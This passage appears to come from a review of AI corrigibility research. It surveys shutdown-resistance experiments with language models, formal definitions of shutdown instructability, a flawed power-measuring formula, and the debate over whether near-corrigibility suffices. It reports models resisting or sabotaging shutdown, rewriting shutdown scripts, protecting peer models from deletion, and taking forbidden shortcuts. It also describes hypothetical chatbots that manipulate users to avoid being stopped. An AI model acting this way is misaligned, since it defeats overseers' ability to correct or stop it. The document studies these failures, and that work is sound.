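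They disagree about how close to the truth a designer's first attempt can get, which the game can't settle, and about what an off switch is for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a machine that lets people switch it off when that serves their preferences, and they were content for the toddler's car to keep driving. Yudkowsky wants a switch that works even when the machine's whole account of those preferences is wrong. He argues that a perfect rule for learning values would produce a machine that does what people want, but that they still couldn't shut it down or correct it.

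The story of a robot with an off switch fits both aims, which give the same answer whenever the robot's model is right. Arbital suggests that for the more demanding kind of switch, an AI would have to believe that its own reasoning about its goal will end up wrong, that people would do better without it, and that this remains true after it accounts for both facts. The nearest known puzzle is Death in Damascus. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts perfectly, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses.

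## Shutdown experiments with language models

The shutdown models described so far are about hypothetical machines. By 2025, language models could carry out tasks on a computer without help, so researchers could run the off-switch scenario as an experiment and count the outcomes.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, gave models a short series of easy maths problems. Each model worked on an isolated computer where it could run commands. One command fetched the next problem, and the model had to submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request for a problem would shut the machine down, which would prevent it from finishing the task.

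*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the final version of this experiment, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete the task.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* quotes rates of shutdown resistance for the three most capable models. With no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction was to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the message also gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

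Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. One might expect the opposite, since the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. Their highest figure, interference in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction, presumably comes from runs with the instruction in the system prompt.

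### Google DeepMind's counter-experiment

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the shutdown warning.

| Instructions about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
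|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |

The team also tested o3 and o4-mini with the last two sets of instructions, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

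As a control, the team restored the original instructions but sent the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance in this test better than a drive to survive, though they could not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

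Gemini's reasoning supports this. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its work. It also often described the shutdown message as a possible trick. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and 89% of those with one, it raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge.

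One reader objected that the advance instruction was hardly ambiguous, arguing that someone taking a maths quiz who had been told to let anyone who asked take their pen would not hide it. A member of the team replied that an escape room was a better comparison. A player who reaches for a key and is told that taking it will end the game early may well assume that the puzzle is to find a way around this.

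A participant in a one-week BlueDot project later repeated part of the work on o4-mini, using Palisade's code. The model interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade reported. It did not interfere in any of another 100 runs with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. Finding no cases in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and finding none in 1,000 runs would be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

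### The missing ranking and the meaning of "resist"

In the original test, a model was given a set of problems to finish and then told of a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them. Nobody had told the model whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. These requirements conflict, and one sentence in the prompt can rank them. A similar conflict arises from the word "otherwise" in Thornley's third condition.

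Telling models to put shutdown ahead of the task didn't always work, however. Grok 4 still interfered in 67% of runs. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test, they were less effective than DeepMind's prompts. The team took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, which makes the test a poor way to measure a wish to survive.

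Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. DeepMind's successful prompt both ranked shutdown above the task and told the model to keep requesting problems. The team had added the second instruction after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. So the rise from 84% to 100% doesn't show how much the ranking achieved on its own.

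The word "resist" was also undefined. Palisade counted only successful interference as resistance, while DeepMind counted any action other than an immediate request for the next problem. The same behaviour could therefore get different scores.

| After the warning, the model | Palisade's measure | DeepMind's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the next problem at once | No resistance | Compliant |
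| Saves its answers, then requests the next problem | No resistance | Non-compliant |
| Does nothing, thinking this is how to accept shutdown | No resistance | Non-compliant |
| Tries to interfere and fails | No resistance | Non-compliant |
| Interferes and finishes the task | Resistance | Non-compliant |

Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it resisted shutdown, in Palisade's sense, in the other 93% of runs. In many of those runs, it tried to submit early or save results, as a considerate employee might before a computer restarts.

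### Did the instruction remove the reasoning or outweigh it?

In the comments on DeepMind's write-up, a critic accepted the results but not the explanation. The critic thought a model may well work out that staying on helps it achieve its goal, but still allow shutdown because it gives more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, the clarified prompt addresses only one symptom of this reasoning. The model could still take other unwanted actions that help it achieve its goal, such as reporting its user to the government, and nobody can list all of these in a prompt. The critic also expected this kind of reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

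A member of the team replied that a model might avoid shutdown only because shutdown would prevent it from doing its current task, or because training had given it a general tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The team member thought the first explanation was enough to account for the results, and no longer saw the experiment as evidence for the second.

A model that concludes anew in each session that staying on is useful will behave much like one that always wants to stay on, so the critic's argument never depended on a lasting desire to stay on. Theoretical arguments for shutdown avoidance, such as Thornley's, also require only a preference about what happens next.

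The two eventually agreed on what they disagreed about. The team member thought that if people can set a model's goals and limits in plain language, the worst dangers become fairly manageable, because an operator can always write that shutdown comes first. The team member therefore distinguished a model that takes its goals from the prompt, which is a powerful and dangerous tool, from a model with its own goals, which is a dangerous agent. The critic thought this distinction mattered less, because almost any goal would give the model the same reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown.

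The critic also asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have worked without mentioning shutdown. The team member didn't think so, because a model in such a strange situation can't tell what the user intends. That seems a significant concession, because it means whoever writes the prompt has to foresee the conflict, and Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button partly for situations nobody had foreseen.

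DeepMind's main results can't settle the argument because both sides would predict them. Both sides would also predict compliance in the control, since a model that has finished its task has no task-related reason to keep running. The version with the wipe and replacement is a better test of a general wish to survive, but only if the model believed the threat. Palisade had found in 2025 that models resisted more often when told they would never run again. The two findings are compatible if models have a weak preference for survival that a clear enough instruction outweighs.

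Another reader suggested a more decisive experiment, in which the goal that conflicts with shutdown comes from fine-tuning rather than the prompt. A team member expected resistance to shutdown to be stronger in that case.

Thorstad objects to how much people infer from the maths test. None of the tasks could cause serious harm, all the results come from a single kind of task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite an instruction came from Grok 4. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) were similarly cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not an estimate of probability, and gave no study a high rating for whether its findings would carry over to real use. They add that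 responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour.

### Unclear rules and useful shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They gave ten models seven office tasks on simulated computers, such as saving a training run before a cost-control system ended it or submitting analyses before a machine went out of service. Each task had an official route and a shortcut. Some shortcuts meant interfering with shutdown controls, and others meant things like spending another team's budget. The researchers then changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each. The rates below are calculated from the counts and differences they report.

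| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 1.9% |
| Same, but the task is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 8.1% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route is blocked | 17.6% |

Vague rules made shortcuts more common, which is consistent with DeepMind's explanation. But the largest increase came when the rules were clear and the shortcut was the only way to finish. Even with permission, models rarely took a shortcut that served no purpose. The last two results suggest that a shortcut's usefulness affects whether models take it, apart from what the rules say.

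Misreading the rules also doesn't fully explain the behavior. The researchers confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut to complete its task. In 69 of them, the model had first opened a document setting out the relevant rules, and in 74 it had first tried the official route.

However, the behaviour was uncommon and varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked condition with the Gemini models on the three tasks with the highest rates, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. A clearer prompt therefore made the behaviour much less common, but didn't eliminate it as it had in DeepMind's maths test.

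### Protecting another model

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes two studies from March 2026 with contrasting findings. In one, Google DeepMind researchers examined earlier experiments in which models had resorted to blackmail or other scheming to avoid shutdown. They found that this behavior depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such wording, the risk fell almost to nothing, and the researchers noted that businesses hardly ever write prompts like that.

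In the other study, Dawn Song's team at two University of California campuses left such wording out and tested seven models at a fictional AI company. One model had to assess another's work or manage its files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the first model to prevent this, but all seven models tried to protect their peers at least some of the time. When its past interactions with the peer had been good, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more openly, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeals process.

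The goal of finishing the assigned task can't explain these results, because protecting the peer meant doing that task badly. But the scenarios included documents about the relationship between the two models, and a model might have treated these as a cue for how the story should go. Song's team doesn't know what caused the behavior, but its possible explanations include role-playing, patterns learned from training text, an overly broad idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve models.

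One comparison in the study fits DeepMind's March finding quite well. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when no peer was present and in an average of 31% when one was. Removing the wording about goals seems to have left very little ordinary self-preservation in that model, but adding a peer produced much more.

### Who sent the request?

A real shutdown request might reach an agent as a line of text in the middle of its work, and the agent may have no way of knowing who wrote it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem in *ShutdownMod*. The researchers include Thornley, whose theorems helped motivate such tests.

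The method is to cut off a recording of an agent at work, insert a request to stop and observe what a model does next. The experiment combined 150 software tasks or sessions, six kinds of request, ten positions in each recording and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. Each model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

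The rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another set, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers. Biyani and colleagues had also run a smaller version without the signature check. In a further test, they hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read. The correct response to these requests was to keep working.

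| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the sender, and it ignored nearly all the false requests, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of them. Fable 5 appears far more resistant to shutdown than Gemini in the middle column, but much of that apparent resistance may have been reasonable caution about a message from an unknown source. The signature check supplies the missing detail, which is the sender's identity. We can't be sure that the check accounts for the whole improvement, because the version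 with it also added a reminder to every request, and most of the extra non-compliance in the version without it consisted of agents silently carrying on.

Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check, although these were less than 1% of all responses in that setting. Agents often gave unfinished work as the reason. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown, then asked for a delay because it had completed a fix but not submitted it. In another, it was told to stop because the budget was running out, and it treated this as a reason to work faster. The reasons models give may not be their real ones, but these resemble what Gemini wrote during the maths test.

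The recorded conversations also partly address the objection that models can recognise a test. Two other models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Developer conversations that included the shutdown exchange scored 0.788 on average, close to the 0.807 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. Transcripts from the programming benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher.

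But an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a shutdown request would get a perfect score on this test. Preventing the request was half of what Soares and colleagues worried about, and Biyani and colleagues leave it for future work. Their agents also have only the goals that the prompt gives them, so no one has yet run the experiment that might settle the argument under DeepMind's write-up.

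Shutdown tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro have produced very different results, perhaps partly because ignoring a request differs from interfering with a mechanism. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no say over the findings. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model interfered with its shutdown mechanism in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails. In *ShutdownMod*, a model of the same name had no mechanism to interfere with, and it failed to stop in 1.7% to 8.5% of tests.

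Outside a test, it can be harder still to say what counts as resistance. 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a workplace chat that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it updated its settings and moved itself to the new system.

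These actions were helpful maintenance if the researcher wanted the assistant back after the update, but they would have defeated the purpose if the aim had been to stop that particular model. The OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams did not consider the behaviour misaligned, but warned that reasoning about shutdown and preparing for it could make a model's other failures more serious.

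## Attempts to define corrigibility exactly

People want a machine that accepts correction to do more than shut down on request. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Shapira asked for an example of corrigibility among living things, and Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, chose a good personal assistant. Such an assistant comes back from an errand to tell the boss about a decision the boss should make, or about something the boss may not know. Harms distinguished this from merely being correctable. He said OpenAI could retrain GPT-5, but only because the model was too weak to stop it.

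Most people would recognise this assistant, but the description doesn't specify how far the assistant may shape the decisions it brings to the boss. Every attempt to define the idea exactly has had trouble with this question.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt use the example of a highly capable chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. Some users value the conversation and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that nobody asks it to stop, and if somebody does, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

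In Carey and Everitt's model, the agent acts, the human may request shutdown (H = 0), and the agent responds. A separate variable, S, records whether the system and any subagents have actually shut down (S = 0), so the model can represent an agent that tries to stop but has already built subagents that won't, or a human who unplugs the system. Unlike Soares and colleagues, Carey and Everitt also include the human's utility, U, with 0 as a neutral level.

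They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. The first is *obedience*:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

This means that if the human requested shutdown, the system would certainly shut down. The do() sets the request by intervention, so the condition doesn't depend on whether the human ever makes one. A chatbot that charms every user into staying would trivially satisfy a rule about the requests it actually receives, because it never receives any. S covers subagents, so the chatbot also can't satisfy the formula by handing the conversation to a copy before switching itself off.

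Obedience is worth little if the order never comes. The second condition, *vigilance*, is about the human:

If E(U | what the human has observed) < E(U with S = 0 | what the human has observed), then H = 0

A human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they have seen, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. The agent must ensure that the human is always vigilant, so a chatbot that obeys every order but uses threats to prevent inconvenient ones fails. A vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary, and someone who always requests it is vigilant however little they know. Knowing more about the agent's plans lets them be vigilant with fewer requests.

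There is still a way around both conditions, which is for the agent to make itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot has made a user so dependent that carrying on is worth −5 to them and stopping is worth −10. A vigilant user has no reason to stop it, so the chatbot has no order to disobey, and the user is worse off than if they had never met it. The third condition, *caution*, closes this loophole:

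E(U with S = 0) ≥ 0

Shutting the agent down must not leave the human below the neutral level on average. In this example, shutdown leaves the user at −10, so the chatbot fails this requirement.

An agent that meets all three conditions can't make the human worse off on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the human does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, which the caution condition guarantees is worth at least 0.

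### The chatbot that manipulates and then disobeys

A drawback of this definition is that somebody has to watch the agent all the time. Carey and Everitt therefore compare it with *shutdown alignment*, which requires the agent to shut down, whether or not the human asks, whenever continuing would be worse given what the human has observed.

Suppose continuing the conversation is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the user, and stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys the user without manipulating them gives the user an average value of 1/2, because it continues when the conversation is worth 1 and stops otherwise. A second chatbot manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. Users who would be better off stopping ask it to continue, so it stops. This chatbot is shutdown aligned, and it also gives the user an average value of 1/2 if the manipulation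 does no other harm. But it isn't shutdown instructable, because it disobeys.

Both chatbots fit the description "a chatbot that stops when it should." Their average results can't distinguish them either, because shutdown alignment combined with caution also guarantees that the human doesn't lose on average. Carey and Everitt distinguish them by asking what would happen if the user changed their mind. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the second chatbot would score −1, whereas shutting it down would score 0.

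Alexander Turner had earlier proposed a test of this kind, called *non-obstruction*. An agent passes if, across a range of values the human might have had, the human would do at least as well with the agent running as with it shut down. Carey and Everitt consider every change of values that leaves the human as vigilant as before, and prove that an agent passes for all of them if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The agent doesn't have to be cautious, because the test compares running it with shutting it down, and an indispensable agent does well in that comparison.

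The second chatbot can safely ignore instructions because it can work out what the user really wants. Carey and Everitt show that an agent that remains uncertain about the human's values can't do this. If such an agent is shutdown-aligned and cautious, can reliably shut down, and doesn't shut down every time, it has to let a vigilant human decide and follow the requests it actually receives.

### What the behavioural definition permits

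In the informal definition that Soares and colleagues gave in 2015, a corrigible agent must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Attempting involves intent, so translating this directly into mathematics would require a formal account of intent. Carey and Everitt preferred to define everything by behaviour and its consequences. This makes their property, shutdown instructability, easier to test, since nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximizes a utility function. It also makes the property depend on the particular human as well as the agent, so the same chatbot might have it with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

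The drawback is that some manipulation remains acceptable. The agent may influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

They say that their conditions at least stop an agent from avoiding shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. The claim about withheld information seems too strong. Suppose the conversation is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to the user, stopping is worth 0, and the chatbot knows which value is correct but doesn't tell the user. Given what the user has observed, continuing is worth 1 on average, so a vigilant user needn't stop the chatbot. If the chatbot would obey an instruction to stop,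 it is shutdown instructable. Had it told the user what it knew, the user would have stopped it in the bad cases and averaged 1.5. The conditions guarantee that the user won't lose on average, but not that the user will be properly informed.

Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm, which maximizes any chosen reward among the policies that meet the three conditions. It works by definition, but vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the human's true utility function. They point out that anyone who could write that function down could build a machine to maximize it and would have little need for corrigibility. They see the definition mainly as a target for methods that don't require full knowledge of human values, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or penalizing irreversible effects. Some of these methods will probably fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with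 probability one.

### Measuring a person's power

Harms thinks it is a mistake to define corrigibility one piece at a time. He compares this to growing an animal's organs separately and then stitching them together, when each organ needs the others to stay alive. He has listed more than 30 properties that a corrigible agent should have, and told Shapira that even a complete list would not settle how to balance them when they conflict. He hopes that they all follow from the single aim of keeping the *principal* (the person in charge) in control. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making this the overriding objective of large AI models.

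In 2024, Harms tried to turn the aim into a formula. He needed a measure of power, which he understood as the ability to get what you want *by acting on it*. His example is Queen Alice, whose servants bring her food. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she orders her favourite 90% of the time.

| Servants | Average value of her meal | Alice's power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | about 31 |
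| Always bring what she orders | 70 | about 57 |
| Read her face and always bring her favourite | 80 | 0 |

The servants in the last row feed Alice best, but she has no power because her orders make no difference. To capture this, Harms's measure scores how well Alice's order would serve her values if her *real* values were different, so that servants who ignored the order would get it wrong. It then subtracts a baseline, which is how much she would value the meals that people with randomly chosen values would get. In the first two rows, the baseline is 13.3, the simple average of the values she places on the three foods.

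An AI that maximized only people's power would brainwash them if that made them more powerful. Harms therefore multiplied the gain in power by a second number, which falls as people's values move away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.

Harms called this crude, because it discourages not only brainwashing but also a conversation about the history of philosophy. A reader noticed that it also stops the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, since that manipulation would have changed their values if the AI had done nothing. Harms agreed, and added that the AI might manipulate people itself to give them the values they would have had without its interference. Krakovna and colleagues' robot put the rescued vase back on its belt for much the same reason. Harms suggested imagining the AI idle for only a moment at a time, which would help. But "manipulation"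 still had no satisfactory definition, even before anyone found the more serious error in the formula.

### The error in the baseline

The error is easiest to see in a simplified version, where people's actions reveal exactly what they want and the AI can bring about any outcome:

Power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The rule f takes the person's real values and the values their action expresses, in that order, and gives the outcome the AI brings about. In the first term, the person has values v′ but acts as someone with values v would. In the second, they have values v′ and act accordingly. Both outcomes are evaluated using v.

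Suppose there are only two possible sets of values, A and B, which are equally likely. Each has a best outcome, worth 1 to people with those values and 0 to people with the other set. The AI can also ruin the world, which is worth −10 to everyone. We can compare two rules for the AI. The obedient rule always delivers the best outcome for the values the action expresses. The other rule does the same when those values differ from the real ones, but ruins the world when they match.

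| Case | Obedient rule | Ruinous rule |
|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| v and v′ differ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The ruinous rule scores highest by a wide margin, and making the ruin worse would raise its score further. In real life, people's actions usually match their values, so an AI that maximized this measure would usually bring ruin.

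Harms subtracted the baseline (the second term) so that a powerless person would score zero, but this also lets the AI gain by making the baseline worse. He had thought this was safe because in the second term the AI never learns v, the values used to score the outcome, and so can't aim to displease the person who holds them. However, the AI doesn't need to know v to choose an outcome that nearly everyone hates. Ruin doesn't lower the total score through the first term either, because the AI brings it about there only when v and v′ are the same, and then the two terms are identical and cancel.

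In 2024 Harms had noticed a milder form of the problem, in which an AI could score well by making the outcome for one set of values as bad as possible for people with other values. He wrote that the subtracted term probably needed more thought. He found the full error in 2025, while working through a toy problem at another researcher's request. No researcher who read the original seemed to have spotted it, though he doubted many had checked the mathematics.

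The obvious fix is to delete the baseline. In the example, the obedient rule then scores 1 and the ruinous rule −4.5. Harms worries that when an instruction is unclear, such an AI would serve whichever values are most common in the fixed distribution. If most of those values would benefit from a more powerful AI, it might gather power first and settle the ambiguity later.

Another patch keeps the baseline but stops the person's real values there from being tied to their action. Ruin then makes both terms worse by about the same amount, and the obedient rule wins by 0.5 to 0.25. Harms rejects this patch too, because it is more complicated, still has the minus sign and doesn't seem to express what power means. He now recommends keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale, but still thinks corrigibility is the right goal.

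### Five utilities with different weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, returns to a list of separate properties. It enforces the ranking of its five utilities by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. The example weights below meet the paper's conditions when the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1.

| Part | Score | Example weight |
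|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 70 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in whether the off switch will work | 50 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything it says is true, otherwise −1 | 40 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other goals' prospects | 30 |
| Task | How well the job goes | 1 |

With these weights, acting without permission loses the agent 140 points on deference. The most it could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task is 80 + 30 + 2 = 112, so it waits. Likewise, the smallest impact penalty, 3 points, exceeds the 2 points it could gain on the task. The ranking depends on the task score having a limit and the penalties having a minimum size. Where penalties can be arbitrarily small, the paper suggests rounding each one up to at least a fixed size, although a trivial side effect would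 then receive the same penalty as a slightly larger one.

The first theorem covers a single round of the off-switch game in which each player may know things the other doesn't. Every optimal assistant waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and only then pursues the task. This holds regardless of what each side can see or how unreliable the human is. The result avoids the reversals that Garber and colleagues found, where giving the human more information led the assistant to wait less.

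It does so by rewarding the assistant for waiting. In the original off-switch game, waiting was the best way to serve the human, whereas here it is a goal in itself. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, always waiting lowers the pair's payoff unless they can talk. Nayebi's assistant can send messages, so it could tell the human which code it had, but its truthfulness score is the same whether it says nothing or gives a full explanation. If the task score is wrong, the assistant might have no reason to mention the relevant fact. The paper relies on the impact penalty to catch statements that are true but misleading, so catching them depends heavily on which goals someone includes in that penalty.

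The paper proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent, so an agent that obeys can still do harm. To show that the paper's agent is beneficial, Nayebi borrows Carey and Everitt's theorem but assumes a vigilant human from the start, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the human is vigilant.

The second theorem allows for errors in learning and planning. With the example weights, if the agent's plan is within 0.01 of the best possible and its learned utility is never off by more than 0.01, the chance that it acts without permission, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most about 5%. This kind of bound is useful, but it requires high accuracy, since the total utility here ranges over about 300 points.

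The third theorem extends this to many rounds and to agents that create helpers. In the workshop version, published in February 2026, its conditions are much narrower than the summary suggests. Each safety margin has to be larger than anything later rounds could offer. But the margin that protects low impact can't exceed the weight on low impact, while later rounds put all the weights at stake. The inequalities imply that the conditions can hold only if the agent values a point in the next round at less than a tenth of a point now. If the smallest penalty is 0.1, that limit is about a ninetieth. An agent that short-sighted would be of little use for a long project.

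The guarantee of net benefit over many rounds is weaker still. The paper's formula allows some error only if the worst expected task score in any round exceeds the highest possible score, which can't happen. If the two are equal, the formula allows none.

The theorem assumes that each helper inherits the same five utilities. The paper also proves that, without such restrictions, no program could decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever misbehave, although an auditor can check a limited number of steps.

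The designer still has to choose the other goals in the impact penalty, train the agent to compute all five scores, and decide what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for a step. This last baseline is the one that had Krakovna and colleagues' driverless car let go of the wheel. Nayebi presents the framework as a guide to what developers should try to estimate, not as a ready-made solution for current language models.

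### Whether nearly corrigible is good enough

Developers could not simply build any of these definitions into a machine, so it matters a great deal whether a rough version would be enough. Paul Christiano has argued that it would. In his view, even an agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly will know that the overseer wants the approximation to improve, so it will help improve it. Designers would therefore only need to get close enough for the agent's own efforts to bring it closer. Christiano compared this to walking along the floor of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

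Harms used the same idea to explain why corrigibility is a better target than other simple goals. If training goes slightly wrong, a machine that is supposed to want only to switch itself off may instead want never to be switched on again, and take over the world to make sure. Another flawed version might switch itself off, but then nobody learns how to fix it. A machine that is almost corrigible might notice that a trick would make it dangerous and report this to its developers, who could then repair it. Harms told Shapira that a near miss would still care about much of what a corrigible agent cares about "by the definition of 'near'".

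That makes the claim almost true by definition, and Harms no longer likes the metaphor. If "near" means behaving almost like a corrigible agent, a near miss is fairly safe. But developers change behaviour indirectly, through a network's parameters or training, and nobody can guarantee that a small change there produces a small change in behaviour. Perhaps neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Developers would then need an entirely different kind of machine to get any further, even if a network's behaviour were already near the goal.

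His own formula illustrates the gap between the two meanings, though it concerns mathematics and not a trained network. Deleting one term is a small edit, but in the example above it changes the best policy from a ruinous one to an obedient one.

Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who helped change Harms's mind, raises a different objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He argues that developers will run out of visible problems long before they have fixed the ones that matter. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks and poor handling show up on the lake, so they are easy to fix. To prepare for the storm, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

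For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen gives human examples of flaws that might then come to light. Someone may follow a habit that pleases their parents until they examine it and find that they don't endorse it. Someone else may behave well to satisfy an imagined overseer, who turns out to be easy to fool. An AI with a similar flaw could honestly want to help its developers but fail to report the flaw because it doesn't know about it. If a worrying sign does appear, the developers' easiest response is to train it away, which may remove the sign but leave the flaw in place.

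One commenter thought there was a stage in which the AI starts to notice a problem while it still wants to report it. Gillen replied that people usually stop endorsing a habit the moment they see through it. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy, in which the developers are like a pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time, and he agreed that the pastor sometimes succeeds. He still expects an AI to change faster than people do, because it will have more ways to improve itself.

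The same reader asked whether the argument assumed that the AI had no underlying corrigible motive. Gillen called it "just an underspecification argument", meaning that many different motives would pass every test the developers can run, and the improvement process doesn't select the right one. CoinRun's agent was a small example of this.

Christiano's reasoning seems right for one kind of error. If an agent truly wants to be corrected and is wrong only about what its overseer likes to eat or read, it has every reason to accept help. His defenders can add that the same argument covers all such mistakes. But it doesn't cover mistakes in the agent's wish to be corrected, which are the ones Gillen has in mind. How common those would be is a separate question. Gillen considers failure nearly certain, but he reached that estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every test, and he admits that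 this method could mislead in either direction.

Gillen and Harms agree that corrigibility would be a better target than human values if anyone knew how to hit it, because people could then correct other mistakes. They disagree about whether the idea is simple enough to be learned through training. Gillen points out that what looks simple to a person may not be simple for a neural network to learn.

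As a first test, Harms has suggested describing situations to people or AI models and asking what a perfectly corrigible agent would do. Close agreement would be evidence that "corrigibility" refers to a single idea, but not that training could instil it. Harms told Wilbin in an October 2025 interview that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

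## Eliciting latent knowledge: what counts as an honest answer

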